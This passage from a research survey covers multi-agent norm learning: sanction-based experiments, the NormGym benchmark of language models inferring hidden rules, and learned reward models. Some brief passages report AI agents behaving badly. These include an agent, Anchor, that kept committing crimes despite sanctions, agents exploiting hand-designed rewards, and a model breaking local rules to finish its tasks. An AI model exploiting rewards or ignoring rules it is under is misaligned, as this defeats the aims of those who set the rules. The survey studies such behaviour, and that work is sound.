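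In the preprint, the benefit tended to be larger when more agents shared the world, when there were more colours of berry, or when the poison took longer to act, but it did not rise steadily with any of these. Among groups of six to ten agents, for example, it was largest with eight, the standard number. A useless rule can therefore help a group, but the experiment does not show how often one would.

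### What the berry world took for granted

The designers chose which berries were forbidden, made the marks appear and gave rewards for punishing marked agents. The agents had to learn everything else, from moving to aiming the beam. Köster and colleagues say that they did not show how the norms themselves emerge.

The reward for punishing removes the second-order free-riding problem that undermined Axelrod's norms game. A punisher lost 2 points in Axelrod's game but earns 15 here, nearly as much as it would get for eating four healthy berries.

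The important rule also protects only the agent that obeys it, because eating poison harms nobody else. This makes the rule more like a health warning backed by fines than a norm of cooperation, and it lacks the conflict of interests that Bicchieri requires.

The result is mixed on the four questions for recognising a norm. The whole population punishes by the same rule, and the agents apply it even in an unfamiliar room. Bystanders clearly respond to breaches. But no other rule could have arisen, because the program fixed this one. The agents also don't need to form expectations about what others think they ought to do. They only have to learn which berries lead to a loss and which agents are worth hitting.

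### Groups that choose their own rules

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, did not specify the content of the rule. Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that takes a scene as input and predicts whether the group would punish the agent in it. The classifiers learn from a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have fired at another, with firing counted as disapproval and holding fire as approval.

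If a classifier predicts disapproval with probability p, its error is −log p when the agent fires and −log(1 − p) when it does not. A prediction of 90 per cent therefore gives an error of 0.11 if the agent fires and 2.30 if it does not. Training reduces the average error.

The agents also have a built-in motive to punish as the group does. An agent gets a bonus for firing at another when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for firing when the classifier does not. It gets no direct reward for obeying the rule, but learns to obey because others fire at it when it disobeys.

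In one of the two test worlds, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in a colour of their choice. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best with a single crop. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and half get twice as much from green. The agents must settle on a colour and get enough of the group to plant it, even though planting takes time away from eating. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been planting.

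Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier came closer to a single crop and earned more than groups of ordinary reinforcement learners. Their most common colour made up more than half of the berries on average. They fired about as often as the ordinary learners, so the gain must have come from choosing their targets differently. Agents that planted the dominant colour were less likely to be hit than those that planted another colour or nothing.

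Groups settled on different colours, including blue. If a group's early random behaviour favoured blue, the classifiers learned to label blue as approved and the agents punished deviations from it. The group then kept planting a crop that none of its members preferred. Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour therefore holds for these learners too. A blue group may still do better than one that never agrees on a crop, because a single crop grows faster.

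In the second world, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Vinitsky and colleagues used it to find out which parts of the design mattered, with ten runs for each variation:

| Change to the agents | Effect on the group's earnings |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout | A large early rise, followed by a rapid decline |
| Each agent learns only from sanctions it has seen itself | Better than ordinary learners, but worse than with the public record |
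| The bonus and the penalty are equal | Slightly lower, but still better than ordinary learners |

In the standard version, the classifiers stop learning after 50 million steps. Vinitsky and colleagues are not certain why this is necessary. One possibility is that once nobody breaks a rule, there are no new examples of punishment to learn from, and the classifiers forget what the group disapproved of. Vengefulness can drift downwards in Axelrod's game for a similar reason. If this explanation is right, the norm lasts in Vinitsky's groups partly because the designers stop training the classifiers.

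Even so, these groups meet more of the requirements for a norm than any reinforcement learners discussed so far. The members of a group share a rule, third parties punish breaches of it, and different rules arose in other runs. The classifier also gives each agent a rough version of a normative expectation, since it predicts what others would disapprove of. However, it only forecasts punishment, and the agents' motivation to punish with the group is programmed in.

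A stricter test of expectations would move an agent from a red group to a blue one and replace only its classifier. This would show whether the agent's behaviour is guided by its picture of the group's rule, in which case it would begin punishing those who planted red, or by habit, in which case it would go on punishing as before.

### Newcomers and unwritten rules

An agent might also learn a rule just by watching others follow it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents infer rules from collective behaviour and comply with them while pursuing their own goals. New agents quickly learned the rules from experienced ones, and the rules survived as the population changed. Groups that started with no shared rules could also converge on some, presumably because agents that mistake a coincidence for a rule then follow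 it, which gives others more evidence for it. Morsky's "superstitions" become real in a similar way.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan studied how agents learn rules but left open why agents would want to obey them. In their simulations, agents that are already willing to comply can develop and maintain a shared rule without punishment. A selfish agent would need another reason to comply, such as an expectation of punishment.

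Language models have read about many human norms, so *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 50 arbitrary rules that they were unlikely to know. A newcomer enters a place such as a café or a clothes shop to complete a task among five to nine other agents. The hidden rule might forbid a certain exit, restrict movement to certain turns, require a zigzag queue, or reserve seats for people with a certain shirt colour. The newcomer can break the rule and still complete its task, but each breach brings a penalty and marks it with a red cross for one step. It can also see when others receive a cross.

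The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule and writes down what it thinks the rule is. It then goes through new episodes without changing that belief. An attempt counts as a success only if the newcomer completes the task without ever breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Success in a familiar layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
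| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a rule once it knew it, so its main difficulty was finding the rule. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of its goals, often while breaking the local rules. The comparison does not include the strongest models of late 2026. People succeeded 88 per cent of the time, but this figure takes the best performance on each of 25 rules, with about four attempts per rule, so it shows that the tasks are solvable rather than how well a typical person would do.

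The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It watched others break this supposed rule in 173 moves without any penalty, but changed its mind only after it received a penalty itself.

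This is a serious limitation if, as *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues, a sanction is a social signal that makes some behaviour less likely and has much of its effect on the people who see or hear about it. Vinitsky's classifiers use sanctions this way, since every agent learns from every recorded punishment. The language models in NormGym had access to the same kind of evidence but made little use of it.

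Training helped only slightly. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. Its success rate on new rules rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but the model still hardly changed its beliefs after watching other agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol distinguished rules from common habits. Li and colleagues took the eight rules that it had followed perfectly and made all the other agents add an unrelated behaviour that nobody was punished for omitting. The model never mistook this habit for the rule, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. This is close to Bicchieri's distinction between what others do and what they expect of you, although here the red crosses distinguish the two.

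NormGym tests whether an agent can learn a community's rule and apply it in a new place, which is necessary for a norm to outlast its first members. It does not test whether a norm can emerge. The designers write the rule, the other agents follow scripts, and the program issues the penalties, so no bystander has to decide whether to punish.

Understanding a sanction may not be enough to change an agent's behaviour. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of language-model agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept committing crimes. Its profile instructed it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. In the berry world, punishment lowers the reward that shapes the agent's network, so it changes behaviour whether or not the agent understands it. A sanction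 only gave Anchor more text to read and left the instructions in its profile unchanged. This finding is mostly about one unusual profile, but it shows why experimenters should check that a punishment deters.

### The price of a richer world

The designers of a simulated world can change what an action means. Firing the beam is defection in Gathering, but nearly the same action enforces a rule in the berry world when the target is a marked agent, because Köster and colleagues added marks and a reward for hitting marked agents. Vinitsky and colleagues left out that reward but told the agents which events count as sanctions and gave them a motive to punish in line with the group.

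| | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the rule is? | The designers | The group, through learning | The designers |
| Who punishes? | Learning agents | Learning agents | The program |
| Why punish? | 15 points for hitting a marked agent | A bonus for punishing as the group does | The program does so automatically |

None of these studies shows a group inventing punishment and agreeing on what it means. To show that, a study would need an action such as Gathering's beam, no bonus for using it on offenders, and agents that came to use it against rule-breakers rather than competitors. Even then, punishment would be hard to distinguish from competition. Vinitsky's agents also fire to keep others away from berries, so the number of hits is a poor measure of how well they enforce a rule.

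Extra rewards can produce the behaviour that researchers hope will emerge. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trained two reinforcement learners on encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One was rewarded only for the task, while the other was also rewarded for following three principles drawn from human norms, such as making outcomes predictable. Only the second did about as well as a language model given the same principles. This shows that the principles are useful to different kinds of agent, but the second learner did not discover them from the task alone. Studies of communication have the same problem when they reward agents for influencing others.

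The learning method can also change the outcome. In the Harvest game, agents collect apples that grow back faster where more apples remain nearby. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, gave agents 1 point for each apple and compared two common methods, a deep Q-network and PPO. With the deep Q-network, agents at first stripped the orchard but gradually learned restraint. With PPO, they stripped it and never recovered, even after long training. A researcher who used only one method could easily have mistaken its result for a property of the game.

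Waltman and Kaymak found similar reversals when they varied the learning rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they could derive the reason mathematically. Nobody can do this for networks that learn from images over hundreds of millions of steps. Experimenters can remove one component at a time, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, but may still not know why it matters. Puelma Touzel hopes to narrow this gap in understanding by combining the theory of correlated equilibria with such experiments. A theory could at least predict, before anyone trains an agent, which rules should be stable.

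### Regulating the outcome

Caftory and colleagues suggest that researchers should try to control emergent behaviour, not only observe it. They point out that people usually state social goals for a whole group, such as preserving the orchard or sharing fairly, while agents learn from rewards for individual actions. Designers who translate these goals into rewards by hand often make mistakes that agents exploit. Caftory and colleagues therefore have a program learn the translation.

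Their program compares two complete episodes by a chosen measure, such as the total harvest. It then trains a reward model, shared by all agents, to give the better episode a higher total reward. If the model gives the two episodes totals of s₁ and s₂, its estimated probability that the first is better is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a probability of 73 per cent and a lead of 3 points to 95 per cent. Each agent then learns to maximise the rewards the model predicts for its own actions, which replace the fixed point it used to receive for each apple.

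With these rewards, agents that learned by PPO avoided the collapse and harvested sustainably. In one version, the reward model learned to assign less value to an isolated apple than to one surrounded by others, although nobody had programmed it to protect sparse patches. The researchers could also change the goal without redesigning the method, for example by rewarding peace or equality as well as the harvest.

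This is a sensible approach for someone who runs a fleet of agents and knows what the fleet should achieve. It is less useful where people disagree about the goal or cannot measure it. Caftory and colleagues tested it in only one game, with measures chosen in advance. They warn that similar methods could be used to manipulate people on social media.

It also answers a different question from the one about norms. Caftory and colleagues describe the agents' restraint as a norm that arises from local decisions, but the shared reward model gives every agent a reason to hold back regardless of what it expects the others to do. In Bicchieri's terms, this is closer to a social preference than to a norm. The agents do not have to recognise or punish breaches.

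Researchers still need to study what emerges when agents are regulated. When the only goal was a larger harvest, one version of the method achieved it, but the harvest was divided less and less equally. The researchers noticed because they were also measuring equality, and they corrected the problem by adding equality to the goal.
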